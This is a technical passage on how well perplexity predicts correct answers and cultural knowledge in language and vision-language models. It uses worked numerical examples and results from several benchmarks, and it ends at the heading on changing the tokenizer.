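"Kora", with two tokens and a perplexity of 2.36, has a probability of 1/2.36², or 0.18.

Suppose that an answer's probability is above one half. It is a product of token probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so no token can have a lower probability than the whole answer. Every token therefore has more than half of the probability at its position, and no other token can match it there. Greedy decoding must therefore produce the answer. In terms of perplexity, the condition is:

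PPL(y | x) < 2^(1/N)

| Tokens in the answer | Perplexity below which success is certain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.09 |

The bound gets stricter as answers get longer because perplexity is an average per token. At a perplexity of 1.5, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.67 and is certain to appear, while a four-token answer has a probability of 0.20.

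The guarantee applies to relaxed accuracy, which ignores any text after the answer. It holds only if the model answers from the same context used to score the reference answer, so it can fail if a hint or a chain of reasoning is added. It also requires greedy decoding, because with random sampling an answer with a probability of 0.6 appears in only about 60% of replies.

A model can also produce answers whose perplexity is above the bound. If each of an answer's four tokens has a probability of 0.6, each is the most likely token at its position, so greedy decoding produces the answer. The whole answer has a probability of 0.13, and its perplexity is 1.67, above the bound of 1.19.

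### Rival answers

A rival answer is a wrong answer that competes with the reference answer for the model's probability. Two invented cases with one-token answers show why rivals matter:

| Probability of the reference | Probability of the strongest rival | Perplexity of the reference | Greedy output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | Reference answer |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Rival answer |

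The model answers correctly in the case with the higher perplexity. Nobody could predict this from the perplexities alone.

A correct answer becomes less plausible as perplexity rises, though no realistic perplexity rules it out. A one-token answer with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of 1%. For it to be the most likely token, the model would have to spread the other 99% over at least 99 other tokens, with no more than 1% on each. A model that has narrowed the answer down to a few instruments can't do that. A very high perplexity on a one-token answer is therefore good evidence that the model won't give that answer as its immediate reply.

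With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss even the most probable answer. Suppose "Kora" has a probability of 0.18 and starts with the token "K", at 0.2. Three wrong answers, "Balafon", "Banjo" and "Bolon", have about 0.1 each and share the first token "B", at 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "B" and can then no longer produce "Kora". Results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this lowers accuracy only slightly when answers are short names. Their three models got 21.2% of questions right with greedy decoding, and 22.3% when the researchers picked the most probable answer from 1,000 random samples.

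Part of an answer's perplexity has nothing to do with choosing between answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, split the negative log-likelihood of a correct multiple-choice answer into three terms. The format term is the cost of replying with one of the options at all, the decision term is the cost of choosing the right one, and the rendering term is the cost of writing it as that exact string. When the model has to choose an option, accuracy depends only on the probabilities behind the decision term. With invented numbers, the split for "Kora" might look like this:

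| Term | Event | Probability | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | The reply opens with the name of an instrument | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Decision | The instrument is the kora | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Rendering | The model spells it "Kora" | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Whole answer | | 0.18 | 2.47 |

If the model learned to open every reply with an instrument's name, the probability of "Kora" would double to 0.36 and its perplexity would fall from 2.36 to 1.67, even though the model would be no better at telling a kora from a harp. For open questions, this split is only a way of thinking about the score, because too many different strings lead to the same outcome to add up their probabilities.

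Researchers became interested in rival answers earlier, while trying to forecast benchmark results. Developers could predict a model's loss from the amount of computation used to train it, but not its accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which predictability is lost. They scored models from five families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each score followed training compute on each question.

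On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct choice had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the probability of the correct choice by the total probability of all the listed choices, so that the score also depended on the wrong choices. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

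More training compute typically raised the probability of both the correct and the wrong choices, probably because a model learns what a plausible answer looks like before it learns which one is right. For a given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that these variations don't cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from an unlikely wrong choice to a likely one, the model's answer may change from right to wrong, but the same shift on another question may leave the answer unchanged. The models in the study are old and had at most 13 billion parameters, but the arithmetic applies to models of any size.

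### From single answers to averages

Averaging over questions can make perplexity an even less reliable guide to accuracy. Suppose all the answers in two regions are single tokens. In region A, the model gives half of the reference answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.001. In region B, it gives every reference answer 0.2 and a different answer 0.5.

| Measure | Region A | Region B |
| --- | --- | --- |
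| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 50% | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean perplexity | 501 | 5 |
| Geometric mean perplexity | 33 | 5 |
| Mean probability of the reference answer | 45% | 20% |

Region B looks much better known by either mean of perplexity, although the model gets every question about it wrong. Knowing some traditions well and others hardly at all can cause such a reversal on its own, and may have done so for Eastern Europe in GIMMICK.

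The last row of the table ranks the regions in the same order as accuracy. It averages the probabilities of whole answers, so it is the expected share of questions on which the model would give the reference answer if it sampled one reply to each. If the score leaves out the end marker, this average is the relaxed accuracy to expect from random sampling, apart from a small error because a model can sometimes produce the same text from different tokens. Calculating it requires only the token probabilities already used for perplexity. But it loses the sensitivity that makes perplexity useful for weak models, because probabilities of one in five thousand and one in five million both add almost nothing to the average.

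*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used an average of this kind to predict pass@k on mathematics problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For an answer with only one acceptable form and probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. "Kora" has an 18% chance of appearing in one attempt, so it has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in ten.

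Mathematics problems have no such formula, because many different solutions reach the right result. A benchmark usually supplies one worked solution per problem, called the gold reference. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues averaged the probabilities that a model gave to these solutions and fitted a curve:

−log(pass@k) = ξ₀ + K₀ × [−log(average probability of the gold references)]^κ

The three constants ξ₀, K₀ and κ take different values for each k. The researchers fitted them on models that used little compute, then predicted the results of the model that used the most, which had 12 billion parameters. All the models came from the Pythia family, which has eight sizes and many saved training checkpoints. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the constants settled near their final values even when the fit included only models that had used 100,000 times less compute than the target.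 Fits based on compute, or on model size and training data, required models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

All three methods gave about equally accurate predictions. The method based on gold references was slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, its exponent κ was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute.

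These results support using the probability of reference answers to compare the overall ability of related models. They don't support conclusions about individual questions, because each data point is an average over 128 problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also have no explanation for why the probability of one solution predicts success so well when a problem has many possible solutions. A cultural name has far fewer acceptable forms than a proof or a calculation, so its probability should be a better predictor of correct answers. However, comparing regions means comparing one model's results on different questions, and the Pythia experiment only compared different models on the same questions.

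### Perplexity and recall in ElephantBench

ElephantBench (August 2026) compares perplexity with correctness more directly for factual questions. Its judge model graded a reply as complete if it contained every accepted answer and no wrong one, partial if it contained only some accepted answers and no wrong one, and failed otherwise. Pan and colleagues compared these grades with perplexity in two ways.

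When the questions were sorted into five bins by perplexity for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model, the bins with higher perplexity had fewer complete replies and more failures. Average perplexities from four models were also lowest for complete replies, higher for partial ones and highest for failed ones.

A trend across bins shows how common each grade is at a given perplexity, but it can leave the grade on a single question very uncertain. In the main evaluation, Qwen3.6-27B gave complete replies to only 111 of 1,094 questions (10%). If the bins are equal in size and use these grades, each has about 219 questions. Even if the lowest-perplexity bin contained all 111 complete replies, nearly half of its questions would have partial or failed ones, so a low perplexity would indicate only about a 50% chance of a complete reply to any one question.

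The type of question may explain part of the trend. Across the study's 32 models, complete recall averaged 39% for people, organizations and events but 6% for consumer products and services. If prices also tend to have a higher perplexity than names, a trend would appear across the whole benchmark even if perplexity did not predict recall within either group. The same problem arises when a cultural benchmark has more questions about festivals for one region and more about instruments for another.

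Perplexity in ElephantBench also leaves out reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-120B completely answered about 22% of the questions, 13 percentage points more than with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More than half of these were therefore questions it did not completely answer without the added reasoning. The gain was 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.7 to 4.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters.

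Reasoning can also remove a correct answer. Sources disagree on whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. The smallest Qwen3.5 model gave both years with reasoning off, but only 1818 with it on. In such cases, perplexity measured without reasoning can make the final answer seem more likely to be correct than it is.

### Ranking the reference answer against wrong ones

One remedy is to score incorrect answers as well and compare them with correct ones, as Gekhman and colleagues do. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones, and had a judge model label them as correct or incorrect. They added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions on average.

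They then compared several ways of scoring the candidates. For the question about the Volvo B58 bus, there were two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole answer | 3 of 8 |
| Length-adjusted probability (the inverse of perplexity) | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
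| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 8 of 8 |

The wider results were similar. Across three models and four types of fact, asking the model to verify an answer always worked better than using the probability of producing it, with or without the adjustment for length. The classifier did better still in every case. On average, it beat the best of the other scores by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. A model can therefore distinguish a correct answer from wrong ones even when it is unlikely to produce that answer, and perplexity does not measure this ability.

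Ranking also removes influences that affect all the candidates equally. If a model tends to answer in full sentences, the bare answers "Kora" and "Harp" both become less probable, but their order may stay the same.

With about 1,700 questions, the method requires generating and labeling some 1.7 million replies per model. Gekhman and colleagues say this is why they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The result also depends on which answers are compared. If "Volvo" had been compared only with "BMW engines", every score in the table would have ranked the pair correctly. A single labeling mistake can also change whether a model is judged to have full knowledge on a question.

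A version that needs less compute would use a fixed list of rival answers. For each GIMMICK question about an instrument, an evaluator could take nine reference answers from other instrument questions and score them and the question's own reference answer in the same context. This needs ten short runs and no generated text. The reference answer would often outscore these rivals more easily than it would the model's own mistakes, and some rivals might not be wrong. For example, "lute" is a vague but defensible answer for a tar.

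### Repeated sampling

Sampling many replies can also reveal knowledge that a single answer misses. The models tested by Gekhman and colleagues gave a correct answer at least once in 1,000 attempts on 44% of the questions, about twice their accuracy with greedy decoding. Some of this increase was probably luck, because a model that repeatedly samples plausible names will sometimes produce the right one.

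*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applied repeated sampling to cultural knowledge. Native speakers wrote the benchmark's 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources. The researchers sampled up to 32 replies per question and calculated two scores. Best-of-N counts a question as correct if at least one of the N replies is right, and worst-of-N only if all of them are.

The two scores differed widely, even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the 21 models in the main evaluation. Both scores stayed low on questions where the models had little knowledge. Chen and colleagues call the pattern "stochastic competence" and attribute it to an unstable internal representation of the facts.

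The gap between best-of-32 and worst-of-32 accuracy is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because it grows with the number of samples. A model that answers a question correctly with probability 0.98 has only a 52% chance of being right in all 32 samples. On such questions, best-of-32 accuracy would be almost 100% and worst-of-32 accuracy about 52%, although most people would say that the model knows the answers. The share of correct replies to each question is easier to interpret, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples.

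Unlike perplexity, the share of correct replies covers every wording that the judge accepts, including full sentences and local names. The replies also show which wrong answers the model gives most often. However, sampling 32 replies to each of 1,064 questions requires an evaluator to generate and grade about 34,000 replies per model, compared with 1,064 short runs for perplexity.

Chen and colleagues found that models' own reports of confidence are unreliable, although asking for them would take less effort. Even when they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

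### How reliable accuracy is

When perplexity and accuracy disagree, accuracy may be the misleading measure, for example because models differ in how willing they are to answer. On MSQA, Claude Opus 4.6 got 48% of the questions right and gave no definite answer to 18%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, got 40% right but gave no definite answer to 39%. Of the questions each model attempted, Opus 4.6 got 59% right and Opus 4.7 got 65%. The newer model's lower accuracy may therefore reflect more caution rather than less knowledge.

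Question format can matter even more. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version that asked for an explanation in two to four sentences. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but a human grader rated only 2% of its explanations as fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97% and 26%. Some gap is expected because explaining a custom is harder than recognizing it, but a report could give either figure as the model's accuracy.

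The Igbo study, from October 2026, also compared human and automated grading. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaking linguist each graded the same 1,238 explanations by the other seven models. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 2 and a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Quality graded | Human average | Judge average | Weighted kappa |
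| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 1.494 | 1.580 | 0.833 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 0.112 |

The judge's scores agreed closely with the linguist's on how well the models wrote, but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where the judge's average was more than ten times the linguist's. The judge gave its highest average accuracy score, 1.113, to GPT-OSS-120B, whose explanations received 0.074 from the linguist. Relying on this judge would have made the models appear to have far more cultural knowledge than the linguist found.

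Uzor and colleagues had only one human grader, a linguist who may have been unusually strict. That could explain some of the difference, and having a second person grade the answers would show how much.

Automated judging worked much better in ElephantBench. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol's grades for four models with human annotators' grades and found kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. That judge was a newer model and had the easier task of checking replies of up to three sentences against a list of accepted answers. GIMMICK's open questions are closer to this task than to the Igbo explanations, but its judge was the older GPT-4o, so the ElephantBench result doesn't show how accurate GIMMICK's judge scores are.

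## What the question, image and hints contribute

Low perplexity is a sign of knowledge only if the model has to use what it learned in training to connect the question and image with the answer. A reference answer can also have low perplexity because it is a common word, such as "Drum", that gets a fair probability in any question about an instrument. Or the context may reveal the answer, for example on a label in a photograph of a museum case. An evaluator can begin to separate these explanations by rescoring the same answer with part of the context removed.

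### The gain from context

The gain from context is an answer's log-probability with the context minus its log-probability without it. For an answer y and a context x:

gain = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and each bit means the context doubled the answer's probability. A gain of zero means the context made no difference, and a negative gain means it made the answer less likely.

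A chat model always needs some input, so in practice the evaluator replaces the missing context with something neutral, such as an empty message. She can also leave out the picture but keep the question. If q is the question and v the picture, the total gain splits into two parts:

log p(y | q, v) − log p(y) = [log p(y | q) − log p(y)] + [log p(y | q, v) − log p(y | q)]

The first bracket is the gain from the question, and the second is the gain from the picture. A question such as "Which instrument is he playing?" mostly indicates the type of answer, so it makes "Drum", "Harp" and "Kora" all more probable, and only the picture can raise the probability of one relative to the others.

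Suppose an evaluator asks this question about two photographs, one of a drummer and one of a kora player, and scores each reference answer with and without its picture. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | "Drum" | "Kora" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Probability without the picture | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Probability with the picture | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| Perplexity without the picture | 10 | 100 |
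| Perplexity with the picture | 10 | 20 |
| Gain from the picture | 0 bits | 4.6 bits |

The photograph of the kora player made "Kora" 25 times more probable, which is hard to explain unless the model has learned something about what koras look like or where people play them. The photograph of the drummer had no effect on the model's answer, although perplexity with the picture would suggest that the model knows the drum better than the kora.

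The gain is biased toward rare answers. A probability can't exceed one, so "Drum" could have gained at most 3.3 bits from its picture, while "Kora" could have gained up to 13.3. Ranking world regions by average gain would therefore tend to favor regions with rare reference answers, whereas ranking them by perplexity tends to favor regions whose answers are common words.

A small gain from the picture can reflect knowledge as well as ignorance. One GIMMICK question asks which traditional Guaraní tool for drinking terere, a cold herbal drink, appears in the image. The reference answer is "Bombilla", a metal or cane straw. A model that knows how people drink terere can answer without looking, so the picture would add almost nothing even though the model has the knowledge in its parameters. Models can also learn purely visual facts from text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes language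 models that can do some visual tasks without ever having seen an image.

A large gain from added context does not prove that the model had the knowledge stored in its parameters. If the answer is the name of a festival and a banner in the photograph shows that name, the model may simply read it. The gain alone does not reveal whether the model copied the answer, worked it out from a description or recalled it, so the evaluator has to check what the context contains.

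### Language priors in vision-language models

A model's language prior is the probability it gives to a text without seeing the image. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how this prior affects tests in which a model must match an image with the right caption. They scored each caption by the inverse of its perplexity and estimated the prior by replacing the image with random noise.

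In the ARO-Flickr test, a model chooses among five captions, four of which are scrambled versions of the correct one, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". BLIP, a 2022 vision-language model, found the right caption 99.5% of the time with the real image and 99.1% of the time when noise replaced the image. It barely needed the image because the wrong captions were not normal English. SugarCrepe, a newer test, uses wrong captions that sound natural. On one part of it, BLIP got 93.3% right with the real image and still got 75.9% right with noise, where guessing would give 50%.

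Lin and colleagues then reduced the prior's influence by dividing it out:

score = p(text | image) / p(text)^α

The prior keeps its full influence when α is 0, and the logarithm of the score is the gain from the image when α is 1. Setting α to 1 reduced BLIP's accuracy on ARO-Flickr from 99.5% to 44.5%, because it removed the prior that had ruled out the scrambled captions. On Flickr30K, where the wrong captions are ordinary descriptions of other photographs, it raised accuracy from 34.6% to 58.7%, and an α of about 0.72 raised it further to 63.6%. Lin and colleagues point out that removing the prior completely tends to overrate rare texts, the same bias that favors "Kora" over "Drum".

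*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) applies a more recent version of this idea, using perplexity directly. It defines visual information gain as the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's perplexity without the image to its perplexity with the image. This is the gain from the image averaged over the answer's tokens. For "Kora" in the table above, it is the logarithm of 100/20, or 1.61.

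In one example, only the image changed. The answer described a white cat sitting on the floor next to its bowl. The matching photograph gave a gain of 0.923, cutting the perplexity by a factor of about 2.5. A photograph of a cat of another color gave 0.409. A photograph of a dog gave −0.520, so the description was less probable with it than with no usable image.

A cultural benchmark could use the same control. If a photograph of a West African drummer raises the probability of "Kora" as much as a photograph of a kora player does, the model has probably recognized the setting but not the instrument.

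Lee and Hwang also calculated the gain for single tokens in a set of training data. It was 6.08 for "black" and 5.73 for "flying", but only 0.01 for "of". Averaging over a long answer therefore dilutes the effect of the few words that depend on the image. On two question-answering benchmarks, GQA and SQA, the gains were mostly negative, so the image often made the correct answer harder to predict. They measured this before the model's final stage of training, which may partly explain the result.

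The size of a gain also depends on what replaces the image. Lee and Hwang used a blurred version. *VIG* (2026), which uses a similar measure to train models to reason more briefly, removes the image's tokens. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) uses a uniform gray image, and notes that no model saw such an input in training. A model may respond oddly to it, so some of the apparent gain could come from a bad baseline. Gains are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same replacement throughout.

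A baseline without the image would also help in comparing models of different sizes. The larger Qwen2-VL models could have lower perplexities because they guess better from the question alone, get more from the photograph, or both. Perplexity with the image doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would help to separate the gain from the question and the gain from the image.

### When the context explains the concept

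Researchers can leave out context to test what the model draws from it, or add information that the model may lack. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach, testing whether vision-language models could recognize an unfamiliar concept after receiving an explanation of it.

CROPE has 1,060 yes/no questions about concepts that speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese named as typical of their cultures, and about similar concepts from elsewhere. One question asks whether a picture contains injera, an Ethiopian and Eritrean flatbread. The answer is no, because the picture shows ugali, a stiff porridge. The question includes the name "injera", so the model only has to connect that name with how the food looks.

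Nikandrou and colleagues compared four conditions: no added context, the concept's Wikipedia summary, a Wikipedia image with its caption, and the summary and image together. They averaged F1 scores, out of 100, over three wordings of the prompt. F1 accounts for both wrong and missed answers. Always answering "no" would score about 39.

With the summary alone, all 17 models in this comparison did worse than with no context. Only eight of them could accept an additional image:

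| Model | No context | Summary | Image and caption | Summary and image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VILA | 74.9 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 49.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.1 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| Mantis | 70.8 | 58.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| Idefics2 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| XGen-MM | 69.2 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer 2.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 |

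Three of the eight models improved when they received an image. XGen-MM's gain of about ten points is clear, but Qwen2-VL's gains of two to three points are no larger than the typical differences between prompt wordings. The other five got worse in every condition.

The added material helped people. In a study by Nikandrou and colleagues, participants who mostly did not know the concepts scored 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the image and 80.9 with both. The models could also use the summaries for easier distinctions. When the picture showed something from a completely different category, such as an animal instead of a drink, most models' scores rose with the summary or fell very little.

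One reason for the lower scores is that the summary made every model answer "yes" more often. Reading a paragraph about injera may make a model more likely to report injera, whatever is in the picture. A long hint could similarly change an answer's perplexity without adding any information about the photograph. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may use such explanations much better.

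Even current models can fail to apply information in their prompt. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, wrote harder versions of questions from Korean benchmarks, which required the same knowledge but more judgment in applying it. Among the errors of three Korean models, the share that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. Such failures persisted when the prompt supplied the necessary facts.

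This is probably a smaller problem for naming an instrument or festival, which depends mainly on recall. Kim and colleagues classified 61% of 7,340 existing Korean questions as needing only recall, and about 70% of the three models' errors on those questions came from missing or incorrect knowledge.

### Familiar names and popular pages

The appendix to CROPE contains a perplexity experiment that could easily be mistaken for a test of cultural knowledge. Nikandrou and colleagues measured how well PaliGemma, a small Google vision-language model, could complete the captions of Wikipedia images. They grouped the captions by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about the concept. "Cat" has pages in 267 languages and "Thavil", a South Indian drum, in 11. Perplexity was lower for concepts with pages in more languages.

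PaliGemma was scored on whole captions, not on the names of the concepts or on answers to CROPE's questions. A caption about a cat may consist entirely of common words, while one about a thavil may also name a temple and a performer. Sentences about widely covered concepts are also easier to predict because those concepts appear more often in training data. The captions themselves may have been in that data, since developers often train models on Wikipedia. All three factors could lower perplexity even if the model recognized nothing in the image.

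The result is therefore good evidence of exposure but weak evidence of knowledge. Nikandrou and colleagues needed only evidence of exposure, because they wanted to justify using the number of languages as a rough guide to how common a concept is. To test whether PaliGemma also recognized the common concepts better, an evaluator could score the captions again with blurred images. If the trend looked the same, it would come from the language prior. If the gain from the original image over the blurred one also rose with the number of languages, the model would be connecting the concepts' names with how they look.

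A Bengali benchmark from October 2025 provides related evidence from accuracy. Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Folklore*, collected 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia, about 44% of them cultural. A language model wrote a question for each term from the text of its page, with the term as the answer. Six other models then answered the questions with and without that text:

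| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Accuracy with the text (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.1 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Saba | 29.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 27.0 | 85.6 |

Because the text contained the answer, the right-hand column measures how well a model finds a term in a passage, and only the left-hand column gives evidence of parametric knowledge. The two abilities differ enough that Mistral Small came last without the text and first with it. If an evaluator computed perplexities with such a passage in the prompt, the gain from context would probably be very large and show very little about what the model had learned.

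Chowdhury and colleagues also divided the terms into five equal groups by their Wikipedia page views in 2024. Without the text, accuracy rose with popularity, as expected if models learn more about subjects that people often write about. When models had the text, accuracy also generally rose with popularity, apart from a slight fall in the most popular group, even though popularity should matter much less when the answer is provided. Models may pick out and reproduce familiar names more easily, which would give common names an advantage even on questions that require no recall. But popular pages may also be clearer or lead to easier questions.

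The text helped in every popularity group. In earlier English results, by contrast, added context lowered accuracy on the most popular subjects. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from this difference that models need context for Bengali questions no matter how well known the term is. The experiment supplied the right page, so their conclusion depends on a system being able to find that page itself.

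### Naming the country

GIMMICK's region and country hints give a model more information than the question alone, but less than a passage that contains the answer. The table shows how naming the country affects the relaxed accuracy, in percent, of the three Qwen2-VL models.

| Region | 2B, no hint → country | 7B, no hint → country | 72B, no hint → country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 13.33 → 13.68 | 17.19 → 20.35 | 22.46 → 29.82 |
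| Eastern Europe | 8.36 → 12.97 | 10.95 → 15.56 | 21.04 → 28.53 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9.68 → 11.79 | 9.47 → 12.00 | 17.47 → 21.47 |
| Arab states | 6.11 → 6.11 | 8.91 → 11.45 | 13.99 → 20.10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.33 → 10.40 | 9.69 → 13.00 | 13.00 → 19.86 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.03 → 5.54 | 5.79 → 8.56 | 8.31 → 12.85 |

The country hint raised the 2B model's correct answers on Eastern Europe from 29 to 45 out of 347, but on the West only from 38 to 39 out of 285. The model's judge score rose from 25.1 to 32.9 for Eastern Europe and stayed at 28.9 for the West. With the hint, Eastern Europe had the model's highest judge score of any region, even though its perplexity was one of the two highest.

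The hint "Azerbaijan" does not contain the answer "Tar", so a model that gives the right name only after reading the country must already have had the name in its weights. This suggests that the plain prompt missed some of what the 2B model knew about Eastern Europe. Without the hint, the model may have failed to place the photographs in the right country, and so may have given the local names too little probability.

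Naming only the region was much less useful. For the 2B model, it added just two correct answers on Eastern Europe and slightly reduced accuracy in four of the other five regions. "Eastern European States" covers 25 countries, so it does little to help a model choose a name.

The country hint may help by narrowing the guesses. Suppose a model can see that an instrument is a lute but can't tell which one, and divides its probability evenly among 20 names. If four of them are Azerbaijani, the hint raises each of the four from 5% to 25%. The model has used its knowledge of which instruments are Azerbaijani, but it still can't recognize a tar.

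Scoring the reference answer with and without the picture, and with and without the hint, would help to separate recognition from guessing. With invented probabilities for "Tar":

| | No hint | Country hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No picture | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Picture | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model gives "Tar" a probability of 10% with both the picture and the hint, and 8% with the hint alone. Most of the hinted score therefore comes from knowing a famous Azerbaijani instrument. The picture contributes 3.3 bits if the evaluator adds it before the hint, but only 0.3 bits if the evaluator adds it after. The picture and the hint provide some of the same information, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

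Comparing "Tar" with other Azerbaijani instruments, such as the kamancha and the saz, would be a stricter test. If the hint makes all three names more probable by the same factor, it has only narrowed the answer to this group. If adding the picture then makes "Tar" more probable than the others, the model can tell them apart. Schneider and colleagues tried prompts without images on other GIMMICK tasks but not on the picture questions, so their results can't show how much of the improvement on Eastern Europe came from recognizing what was in the photographs.

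## How wording, length and tokenization change the score

Even in the same context, the perplexities of "Tar" and "Kamancha" are not directly comparable, because "Tar" is probably one token and "Kamancha" several. Perplexity is computed over a specific string of tokens, so the same fact gets a different score if the evaluator chooses a longer name, another spelling or another place in the reply, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

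### Long names and short ones

Suppose the answer to one question is a festival's name, which is six tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the other five 0.99. The answer to another question is "Drum", a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1.

| Measure | Festival name (6 tokens, 18 letters) | "Drum" (1 token, 4 letters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
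| Probability of the whole answer | 0.00095 | 0.1 |
| Total negative log-likelihood | 10.0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 10 |
| Bits per byte | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The model is about a hundred times more likely to produce "Drum" than the festival's name, yet the name has the lower perplexity. Nearly all the difficulty is in the name's first token, and perplexity averages that difficulty over six tokens. If the name had ended after one token, its perplexity would have been 1,000, compared with 32 after two tokens and 10 after three.

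The first token of the festival's name mostly tests whether the model connects the question with this festival. The later tokens test whether it can complete the name, which it may have learned from a list of festivals without learning anything else about the festival. A cultural term that splits into many tokens can therefore look well known just because it is long.

Averaging doesn't lower the perplexity in this way for a name that wasn't in the model's training data. If each of the six tokens had a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would be 20, twice that of "Drum". Short local names don't benefit either, because a one-token name has no predictable later tokens to lower the average. Average perplexity could therefore differ between a region with many long festival names and one with many short instrument names, even if the model connected questions with names equally well in both.

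Total log-probability corrects this by ranking the festival and "Drum" by how likely the model is to produce each answer. But it falls with every extra token, so it favors short answers.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared the two rules on multiple-choice tests. A program picked either the option with the highest total probability or the one with the highest average log-probability per token, which is the one with the lowest perplexity. For the largest GPT-3 model, the accuracies in percent were:

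| Test | Highest total probability | Lowest perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 |

Neither rule is better in general. The options in HellaSwag continue a passage, while those in CommonsenseQA are often short names of things, such as "Coffee cup". A question about an instrument is therefore closer to CommonsenseQA, where total probability did slightly better.

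Bits per byte does not solve the length problem. It also ranks the festival's name ahead of "Drum", because it spreads the first token's surprisal over 18 letters instead of six tokens.

An evaluator can at least publish the score of each token. In the festival's case, 9.97 of the 10.04 bits come from the first token. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of breakdown to check whether perplexity depended on the words that ought to matter. They built prompts from pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. If the models had relied only on the grammar, all of the difference in perplexity should have come from "herself" and "himself".

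On the two grammar tasks, the words in question explained at most half of the difference. On a task about ambiguous sentences, they sometimes explained all of it, but not consistently for any model. Full stops also contributed, perhaps because a model predicted that the sentence would continue. Some of the remainder may be harmless, since changing one word can reasonably make later words easier or harder to predict. Prins and colleagues studied whole sentences, not names, but their result is a reason to check which tokens account for a difference in perplexity before treating it as a difference in knowledge.

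### Changing the tokenizer

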